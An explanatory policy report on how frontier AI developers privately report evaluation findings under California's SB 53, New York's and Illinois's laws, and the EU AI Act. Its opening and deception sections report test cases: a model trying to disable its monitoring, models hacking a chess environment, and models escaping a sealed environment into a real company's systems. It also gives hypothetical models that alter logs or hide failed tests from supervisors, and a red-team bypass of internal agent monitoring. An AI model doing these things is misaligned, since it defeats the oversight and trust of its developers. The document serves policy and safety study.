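# Confidential reporting of frontier AI evaluation findings: channels, duties and enforcement

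## What an evaluation finding is and why it might be reported in private

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They test their models during training, before release and while their own staff use them. An evaluation finding is what a test shows about a model's dangerous capabilities, its behaviour or the strength of its safeguards, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Confidential reporting means sending a finding to a public authority under rules that limit its further disclosure. California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules that call for some confidential reports, and several developers have made voluntary promises as well.

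### What the tests cover and who sees the results

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure how much a model could help someone do large-scale harm, for instance by guiding the synthesis of a pathogen or finding an unknown flaw in widely used software. Testers often run them on a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without the usual refusals, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

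Behavioural tests look for conduct that the developer never intended. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study of how the state might regulate AI, gives several examples. When testers gave OpenAI's o1 model the impression that it was being monitored and would be shut down if it acted on its goal, it tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time. Two other models tried to hack their test environment to win at chess.

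Safeguard tests examine the barriers around a model, such as its refusals, input and output filters, and the monitoring of AI agents working inside the company. In March 2026, a staff member of METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing a single software setting was enough to mislabel agent traffic so that the monitors were much less likely to cover it.

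The developer sees nearly all evaluation findings first, and some of them alone. Outside evaluators have mostly worked through remote interfaces and could not see the company's internal systems. Companies also use models internally before announcing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic staff had an early version on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. During that time, a government could learn how the model performed only from Anthropic or from people Anthropic had given access.

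### Results, incidents and violations

If a developer tests whether a model can break into computer networks, and the model breaks into a practice network inside a sealed environment, that is a test result. It may be alarming even though nothing has gone wrong. If the model gets out of the sealed environment and into a real company's systems, as OpenAI's models did at the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, that is an incident. The test score may not reflect the incident, even though it happened during the test.

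Whether anyone broke the law is also a separate question that depends on what the statute requires. A developer can comply with every rule and still have a frightening result, or violate the statute by filing a form late even though its model is harmless.

A near miss falls between a result and an incident. It is an event that caused no incident but could foreseeably have done so. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) want developers to report near misses too. Charnock and colleagues expect that someone will want to leave a near miss out of a summary because it did no damage, even where it exposed an important weakness. The wording of a reporting law matters because a law that covers only incidents would not require the company to report the result from the sealed network.

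### The case for private delivery

A detailed description of a dangerous finding can serve as instructions for misuse. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report biological results, including whether a model can explain how to acquire a controlled pathogen, and the transcripts behind such a result should not be published. Descriptions of defences can also help attackers, which is why companies rarely publish reports from the hackers they hire to test their systems. The case for private reporting assumes that the authority can keep the reports secure. If it cannot, a thief could steal the most serious findings of several companies from one place.

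The second reason to report in private is to protect trade secrets. A full report may describe a model's architecture, its training data or the methods that made it safer, all of which competitors would want. But this justifies secrecy only when the safety information can't be separated from the commercial information, and sometimes it can. A company can announce that a model crossed a danger threshold without explaining how it trained the model. Commercial secrecy is an even weaker reason to withhold information from the authority itself. Delaney and colleagues hold that where a regulator has the legal power to ask for material safety information, confidentiality alone should not justify withholding it.

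The third reason for private reporting, and probably the most important, is earlier warning. A company that expects publicity and lawsuits has an incentive to wait until it is sure of a finding before reporting it. Kolt and colleagues note that an obligation to disclose safety test results could even deter some developers from testing rigorously. Confidentiality makes early reporting less risky for the company, but the warning is useful only if the recipient can act on it. According to Kolt and colleagues, the recipient needs secure systems, staff who understand the material, the legal authority to respond and enough independence to do so impartially. They describe this combination as a new capacity that governments will have to build.

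### The case against it

The main objection to private reporting is that nobody outside can check what happens next. This objection assumes that developers' incentives do not match the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) state both as assumptions of their own work on regulation in *From Principles to Rules*. If both are true, a developer has reasons to play down a finding, and the regulator who receives the private report is poorly placed to notice. Publication would bring in other readers who might notice. Charnock and colleagues add that a wholly secret review puts no public pressure on a developer to fix anything, and that announcing only that a review took place could mislead people into thinking all was well.

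The historical examples that critics of secrecy often use can be weaker evidence against confidential reporting than they first seem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes how tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm of smoking while the companies paid for campaigns of doubt, and how ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. These firms kept much of what they knew from policymakers as well as from the public, so a duty to give the research privately to health or energy officials would have been an improvement.

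The history of tobacco regulation, though, gives reason to doubt that officials will act boldly on evidence that voters never see, because their response was weak even when the evidence was public. In 1964 the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer. The first regulation came in 1966 and, after industry lobbying, required only one line of text on the packet.

Several recent proposals seek a compromise between full disclosure and secrecy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets out four levels of disclosure, starting with full public release, then public versions that omit attack details, then restricted sharing under agreed terms. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) combines high-level public statements with redacted reports and secure audits. For outside assessments, Charnock and colleagues would let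 the developer redact sensitive passages, but the evaluator would control the text and have to state whether the redactions affect the conclusions.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for documenting tests, includes a less demanding idea, a timeline of which audiences received results at each stage. This would answer much of the objection, because the public could learn that an authority had a serious finding in March and took no action until June, without learning what the finding was.

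### Channels, duties and powers

Arguments about reporting get confused because "a reporting system" can mean any of several legal devices. The table lists six of them. In the example, a developer's test shows that an unreleased model can break into a hospital's network without human help. The "designated authority" is the public body that a law or agreement names to receive reports.

| Device | Meaning | The hospital example with little or nothing else in place |
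|---|---|---|
| Confidential channel | A route by which information reaches the designated authority without becoming public, under rules on who may see and use it | The authority runs a secure inbox. The developer may write to it or keep quiet. |
| Duty to report | A legal obligation to send specified information when a trigger is met and within a set time | The law demands a report within two weeks, but the only address is a public docket and silence carries no penalty. |
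| Trigger | The event or finding that starts a duty to report | The developer's own policy lists "breaks into networks unaided" as an alarm level. The model reaches it, and no law attaches any consequence. |
| Access right | The authority's power to demand documents, question staff or test the model itself | Inspectors may test the model, but they have to think of asking. |
| Enforcement right | The power to penalise silence or false reports, or to order a developer to act | The authority could order the developer to lock the model down, but first hears of the result from a newspaper. |
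| Safe harbour | A promise not to use a report against the person or company that made it, within stated limits | The law protects whoever reports the result. Nobody has to report it. |

Duties and triggers are not fully separate, since every duty needs a trigger, even if it is only a calendar date. But triggers can exist without a statutory duty, and Charnock and colleagues describe some that a developer and an outside evaluator could agree on by contract.

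Real arrangements are often just as partial. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety policies, quotes one developer as saying it would "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" if a model posed a serious and unmitigated risk to public safety. That information "may include" evaluation results. The policy has a trigger of sorts, which the developer itself applies, and shows a readiness to use some channel, but it creates no duty to report. The graders gave the developer 50% for sharing its results and noted that it could still decide what to share.

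### What a useful report contains

Kolt and colleagues start from the question of who needs to know. They divide the information into three groups:

- Development and deployment: training runs, computing power, data, current and planned uses. This goes to government only.
- Risks and harms: test results, incidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities. This goes to government, to other developers and to independent experts.
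- Mitigations: safeguards, monitoring and internal procedures, including the occasions when the procedures failed. This goes to the same three audiences.

A developer receives other companies' reports only if it contributes its own. Rivals and outside experts may get versions without the reporting company's name, while government gets the name if it can keep the information secure. Kolt and colleagues concede that anonymity will sometimes fail because the tests reveal which company it is. They also concede that the categories of information overlap. For example, a technique for making a model safer is both a mitigation and part of how the developer built the model.

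The scheme protects commercial secrets better than it contains hazards. Under its biosecurity appendix, only government receives the list of biology papers in the training data, while government, rival companies and outside experts all receive evidence that a model can carry out the full synthesis of a controlled pathogen. The scheme partly addresses this by requiring the experts to have strong information security and by allowing developers to send dangerous findings to only some government bodies. A legislature that borrowed the scheme would probably still want to limit the most dangerous findings to fewer recipients.

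Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should report two sets of test results. The first comes from the model before safeguards are added, and approximates what an attacker could do after using prompts to get around the model's refusals, retraining the model to remove them, or stealing the model. The second comes from the model with safeguards on, and shows how well those safeguards work.

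They demonstrated this on four models from 2024. They estimated knowledge using about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, mild enough that the models hardly ever refused. They measured compliance using 39 open-ended questions that a filter had classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70–75% on knowledge, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests, and the other three with 10–15%.

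An authority that saw only the knowledge scores would treat o1 and GPT-4o alike, and one that saw only the compliance rates would group o1 with Claude and Gemini. An authority that saw both, and set 60% as the highest acceptable knowledge score, would require stronger safeguards for GPT-4o before any release. It could allow o1 to be released through a controlled interface, as long as OpenAI protects the underlying files. The numbers rest on only 39 questions, and Bowen and colleagues present them as an illustration. They also had to estimate raw capability from models with safeguards on, because companies don't share the versions without them, which lends some support to their case for requiring companies to report.

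One objection is that a single good argument for safety should be enough, so there is no need to measure a model's refusals if the bare model cannot do harm. Bowen and colleagues answer that weak refusals in a harmless model are a warning about the next, more capable one. This is convincing for a government that has to plan ahead, but less so for a company deciding whether to release the current model. A more serious limit, which they accept, is that the proposal deals with misuse by people. It offers little insight into a model that deceives its testers.

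Under one proposal, companies would tell the public at least whether a model crossed preset thresholds. Where publishing more detail would be dangerous, they would give the full methods and results in confidence to government AI safety institutes, which would write public summaries.

Delaney and colleagues address deceptive models in their proposal for reports on internal use, which considers two sources of danger: an AI model that acts harmfully on its own initiative, and an employee or contractor who turns against the company. For each, the report should give evidence on means, motive and opportunity. A model's means include its skill at hacking and at automating AI research, and any ability to hide its reasoning. Evidence on motive comes from "honeypot" tests, which give the model an apparently unwatched chance to misbehave, and from logs of real misconduct. Opportunity depends on the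 model's permissions and on how much bad behaviour the monitors catch. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments based on lack of means to fail first, since models keep getting more capable.

The indicators of insider risk are meant for the regulator. They include background checks for high-risk roles, breaches of security rules, the number of staff at each level of access and the number who can use versions with weaker safety filters. A malicious employee could use this list as a map of the defences, so Delaney and colleagues would put it in a separate confidential annex and publish a summary of the material on model misbehaviour. This is more careful than a blanket secrecy rule, because the facts kept secret are the ones a malicious employee could use.

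The developer reports every quarter, but if a more capable model or a serious incident undermines its previous argument for safety, it has 14 days to send a new one. Each report should set out the strongest arguments against its own conclusions and explain what it leaves out. In its 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, METR stated that the model's limited abilities made certain sabotage tests unnecessary. Without such an explanation, an official cannot tell whether the developer left out a test deliberately or never thought to run it.

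## California's reporting law and the state laws that followed it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) already requires a more limited version of the internal-use report that Delaney and colleagues propose. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It also requires developers to report certain incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

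Most test results, even very alarming ones, do not count as incidents under SB 53. Before a model's release, the state usually learns of them only if the developer includes them in a periodic summary.

### Who has to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

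Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Only large developers can be fined for breaking the rules, so a start-up with little revenue that trains a frontier model must report an incident but faces no fine under the act if it doesn't.

The act has a smaller gap during training. A company is covered once it starts a training run of the required size, but the act defines a frontier model by the computing power already used to train it. A partly trained model that has not yet passed 10²⁶ operations may not count as a frontier model, and below that threshold the act encourages incident reports but does not require them.

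### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature defined a "critical safety incident" as any of these four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
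- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and the episode must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

The act uses "catastrophic risk" for a foreseeable, material chance that a developer's work with a frontier model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in the value of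 a company's shares does not count as property damage.

Three of the four events require actual harm. Late amendments narrowed some incident categories "to those that actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The act's separate chapter on employee protections still has a wider definition, which includes theft of model weights that damages only property.

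Under this narrower definition, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model and kept them for later use, the developer would have no incident to report under SB 53 until somebody was hurt. The definition also excludes near misses, which Kolt and colleagues want developers to report, unless they involve deception of the developer.

### Deception inside and outside a test

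Deception is the only event on the list that can require a report before anyone has suffered harm, so it matters most for evaluation findings. But the exclusion for tests means that much of the evidence developers have does not trigger the duty to report.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes a test in which o1 tried to disable its monitoring, under conditions the testers had set up to see whether it would. A developer that got the same result today would not have to file an incident report, whether the model tried this 5% or 95% of the time. Kodama and Chen (2026) read the exclusion for such tests the same way in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for staff at AI companies.

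The exclusion would not apply if the model disabled its monitoring while doing ordinary coding work for the company, but the developer would still have to decide whether the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. For example, a model that hides a failed software test from its supervisor has deceived the developer, but few people would say this materially increases the risk of 50 deaths.

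A harder case is deception during a test of something else, such as when a model being tested for hacking skill alters the logs so that the developer's staff won't notice what it has done. The test wasn't designed to elicit deception, so the act's plain wording seems to require a report if the risk condition is also met. But the developer could argue that its test suite was meant to elicit all kinds of misconduct, and the act gives no rule for deciding what an evaluation was "designed" to do.

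The deception must also be "against the frontier developer". A model that misleads an outside evaluator or another company does not meet this condition unless it also deceives its own developer.

Some exclusion is reasonable because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, often thousands of times, and a duty to report each episode would overwhelm the state with reports. It would also make the company with the most thorough tests look the most dangerous. But honeypot tests provide some of the best early evidence of how a model might misbehave. The legislature could have kept the number of reports manageable by asking for the rate of deception in each test programme instead of a report on each episode.

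The table applies the definition to six findings.

| Finding | Must the developer file an incident report? |
|---|---|
| A test shows that an unreleased model can break into a hospital's network without human help | No. Nobody has suffered harm and the model has not deceived its developer. |
| A model gives testers working instructions for making a pathogen | No, for the same reason. |
| Testers find a simple way around a model's safeguards | No. |
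| A model disables its monitoring in a test designed to see whether it would | No. The exclusion for evaluations applies. |
| A model alters its logs during a test of its hacking skill | Probably, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. |
| A model disables its monitoring during ordinary internal work | Yes, on the same condition. |

### The two deadlines

A developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, points out that the act does not define "discover". The 15 days could start when an automated monitor raises an alert, when an engineer reads the log, or when the company's lawyers conclude, possibly weeks after the alert, that the event was a critical safety incident.

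If the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. This shorter deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so a developer that concluded from a test result that danger was imminent would not have to meet it unless the result also fitted that definition.

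The report can be very short. The reporting form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. The developer may amend its report if it learns more, but need not. The act does not require transcripts, a root cause or a list of corrective measures.

Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. Early in 2026 it had no official reporting system and, according to Mondaq, gave contact details on its website instead. It now runs a secure portal for both incident reports and internal-use summaries, available through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

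### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large developers must send the office "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" that results from internal use of their frontier models. This is the only confidential channel in SB 53 for reporting an ordinary evaluation finding. If a developer finds that an unreleased model can break into a hospital's network, the developer should include that finding in the summary, at least if its own staff are using the model.

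The California Legislature left most of the details to the developer. The summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies and communicates to the office in writing. The act does not specify how long a summary should be, which test results it should include or whether it should describe the case against the developer's conclusions. It also sets no deadline for updating a summary when a new result contradicts it, whereas Delaney and colleagues would allow 14 days.

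A model could go from first internal use to announcement in the three months between quarterly summaries. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it.

The duty also depends on there being an assessment to summarise, so the developer's safety framework matters. Each large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it assesses risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A developer that promises to test each new model before staff use it will have much more to summarise than one that promises a yearly review.

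When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify any redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years, but the act does not require it to send that version to the state.

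### Who can see the reports

Incident reports, internal-use summaries and reports from protected employees are exempt from the California Public Records Act, the law that lets people request government documents. The California Legislature said it exempted them because publication could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Inside the Office of Emergency Services, only staff with a specific need to know may see reports about internal use.

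This keeps the reports away from journalists and competitors, but no provision stops the Attorney General from using a developer's report as evidence against the developer.

The office and the Attorney General may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The sharing clause does not mention internal-use summaries. If a summary described a serious biological finding, the office would have no express authority under that clause to forward it to federal biosecurity officials, though it could forward a report of a much less informative incident. The legislature may have meant to protect the summaries more strongly, but the omission keeps the most useful technical evidence in an emergency-management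 agency.

From 1 January 2027 the office must also send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report will not cover the internal-use summaries either. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, readers may be able to guess which company an anonymised incident involved.

### Penalties and the lack of inspection

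Only the Attorney General can sue a large developer for civil penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The violations are failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow the company's own framework. A statement is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. It is doubtful that $1 million would change the behaviour of companies with revenue in the tens of billions, but the fine is per violation, and a public lawsuit can harm a company in other ways.

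The rule about frameworks lets a developer take on a reporting duty that the legislature did not create. If a developer promises in its framework to notify the government within a week when a model passes a danger threshold, missing that deadline is a violation. A promise to "aim to" share what the developer considers relevant is much harder to break. Developers write their own frameworks, so they have a reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

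Enforcement also depends on the state learning of violations. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no right to demand a developer's test results, question its staff or examine a model. An official who doubts a three-page summary can ask for more, but the developer can decline. The office also cannot order a company to stop using a model. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that there is "no systematic way to verify compliance", which is a fair description of the law's text. The group expects enforcement to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

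### Complying through a federal rule

A developer may eventually be able to meet the incident-reporting duty without reporting to California. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated rule meets California's incident provisions by complying with that rule, and violates SB 53 if it breaks it. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule stops meeting the conditions for designation.

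The federal rule need not require any reports to California, so the state could stop receiving incident reports directly. The internal-use summaries would continue, because a different part of the act requires them.

In September 2026 there was no federal statute to designate. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reported the governor's complaint that no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents. Guidance documents can also be designated, so Congress would not necessarily have to act before a designation.

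SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A secrecy clause in a federal testing agreement might create such a conflict, but the developer would have to show that the conflict was strict and not just an inconvenience.

### The first year

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Scott Singer and colleagues, examines how California should implement SB 53. It describes the law as a way out of a dilemma. If policymakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. It relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and on public bodies to check the companies' claims.

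Singer and colleagues find that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed were documented within about a year. Models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Singer and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious.

They identify several choices that will shape the system for years: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. Sorting matters because a public portal could receive many complaints about ordinary chatbot errors alongside one report of a model escaping its controls. They also call for California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure that government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

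Singer and colleagues' account of "trust but verify" is more persuasive as a plan than as a description of SB 53. The act provides for trust through frameworks and summaries, but its text gives officials few means of verification. Singer and colleagues say that the law should not be the final chapter. One writer has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI, so some of them now have a direct interest in what comes next.

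CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Governor Newsom signed two AI bills in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

The same month, he ordered a review of the state's safety laws and asked experts to consider extending the definition of a critical safety incident to loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. This will probably take a new bill, because the yearly review that SB 53 requires from the state's Department of Technology covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

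The experts reported on 18 November, and none of their recommendations is law yet. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), they recommended wider incident reporting, with the deadline cut from 15 days to 48 hours. They also proposed mandatory independent testing, disclosure of how much computing power companies use to automate AI development, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system.

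For evaluation findings, the definition of an incident matters far more than the reporting deadline. A 48-hour limit would speed up reports of events that already count as incidents, but a developer that found its model could hack into hospitals would still have no incident to report. The proposal for mandatory testing could help more, because someone other than the developer would then see the result.

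### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the final amendments in March 2026. The amendments brought the act closer to SB 53. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

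| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident; regular schedule for internal-use summaries | Critical safety incident; regular schedule for internal-use summaries | Critical safety incident; regular schedule for internal-use summaries |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury |
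| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for urgent cases, an appropriate authority | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Access | No right to inspect | Developers register with the new office, which can make further rules | State can request the full report of an annual independent audit |

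According to Kodama and Chen, New York requires reports within 72 hours, a fifth of the time California allows. Both laws require the same four items in a report and define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York is therefore likely to receive similar reports sooner than California, but to learn little more about test results.

The larger difference is that New York's reports go to a regulator, the Department of Financial Services. The final law gives the department broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The new office could use those powers to specify what a report should contain, which California has left to developers. Like its Californian counterpart, the office can accept a federal standard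 for incident reporting, as Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* explains.

New York also has the higher maximum fine. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, which describes the law before its final amendments, lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, including repeat violations.

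Illinois goes further on access by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to examine their models' risks and safeguards. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the developer publishes a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report, and gives the full report to the emergency agency and the Attorney General on request. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.

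This gives officials a second account of what the developer found, which neither California nor New York provides. But because the audit is annual, an auditor might not discover until December that a model passed a danger threshold in February, and by then the company could have replaced the model twice. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio. California's expert panel suggested that state officials might assign the auditors instead.

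Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all of them. This seems right for incidents, and a company will probably organise its procedures around the shortest deadline. But if New York and Illinois have followed California's definition of an incident as closely as they followed its other provisions, a dangerous result from a sealed test will go unreported as an incident in all three states.

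### Could federal law override the states?

On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump issued an executive order that sought a uniform national policy on AI and discouraged state regulation. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called it outrageous for the federal government to block state rules while passing none of its own (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). SB 53 stayed in force through 2026.

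Congress would have to pass a statute to override the state laws outright. Shortly before California's legislature was due back on 7 December 2026, Wiblin wrote in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that this was "basically off the table" in the final session of the outgoing Congress. He thought a court challenge was the bigger risk. Wiblin has an interest in this forecast because he is campaigning for stronger state rules, and he bases his account of the mood in Washington on private conversations.

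The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representative Lori Trahan, is the bill to watch. According to the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an earlier version combined incident reporting, independent audits and an emergency power with limits on state law in three areas. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the updated November 2026 text contains a federal floor. A floor normally sets a minimum that states may exceed, so California could keep its own reporting duty. It could also designate the federal duty under SB 53 if the federal standard were at least as strict.

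## Reporting to the European Commission's AI Office

California's officials see test results mainly in summaries whose content the developer chooses, but the European Union asks for more. When a developer that follows the EU's code of practice puts a very capable model on the European market, it sends its evaluation results to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to demand documents, test models itself and fine developers. The rules do much less about models that developers use only internally.

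### The duties in Article 55

Under the EU AI Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a model and places it on the market. The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm in the EU. Kodama and Chen explain that these rules bind any frontier developer that used at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. This computing threshold is a tenth of California's.

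Providers must notify the Commission of these models, as the European Commission explains in its published answers about the act. They have two weeks from the moment a model meets the threshold, or from when they learn that it will. Article 55 then adds four duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model, which includes organised attempts to find weaknesses and ways to misuse it;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
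- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks;
- track, document and report serious incidents.

Incident reports go to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, "as appropriate", to national authorities, according to the text quoted on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* page.

Only the last of the four is a duty to report. The act also requires providers to keep technical documentation, which for these models includes evaluation results, but they only have to give it to the AI Office on request. Under the act alone, a provider could find that its model can break into a hospital's network, record this in the documentation, and not tell the AI Office until asked.

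### The framework and the model report

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills most of this gap. Independent experts wrote it, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes the code as a voluntary way to show compliance that neither replaces the law nor exempts anyone from it. The article lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

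Signatories send the AI Office two main documents. The first is a safety and security framework, which describes the company's general approach to assessing and reducing risk. It defines risk levels, the safeguards each level calls for, and the points during development when the company will run lighter tests. After notifying the Commission of a model, the company has four weeks to finish the framework and then five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

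The second document, the model report, matters more for evaluation findings. It covers a single model and contains the evaluation results, a description of the safeguards, any available reports from outside evaluators, and the company's reasons for judging the risks acceptable. The company must also describe the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. Delaney and colleagues similarly propose that developers present the case against their own conclusions.

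The AI Office must have the report by the time the model goes on the market. A provider acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report first. The AI Office would receive the hospital finding, but possibly only on the day customers get the model, and the full details could arrive three weeks later. The provider can release the model without waiting for the office's approval.

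The provider must update the report if it later has reason to believe that its case for safety has been materially weakened, and must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. The Code allows a "reasonable" time to write an update, which is looser than the 14 days that Delaney and colleagues proposed. The provider must then send the finished update to the AI Office within five business days.

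The Code also sets standards for the tests behind the report. According to Kodama and Chen, evaluators should get enough computing power, staff and documentation, with at least 20 business days of access recommended before release. Where appropriate, they should also get a version of the model with minimal safeguards, which would give the AI Office something close to the "pre-mitigation" results that Bowen and colleagues want. The company should also bring in independent external evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

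The public sees much less. Signatories publish summaries of the two documents only as far as needed to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive material and details that would weaken the safeguards.

### The timetable for serious incidents

The model report covers what a provider knows about a model in general. When something goes wrong, a faster procedure applies. The clock starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. Kodama and Chen give these deadlines for the first report:

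| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure suffers serious disruption | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach occurs, for example the removal of model weights | 5 days |
| Someone dies | 10 days |
| People's health or fundamental rights, property or the environment suffer serious harm | 15 days |

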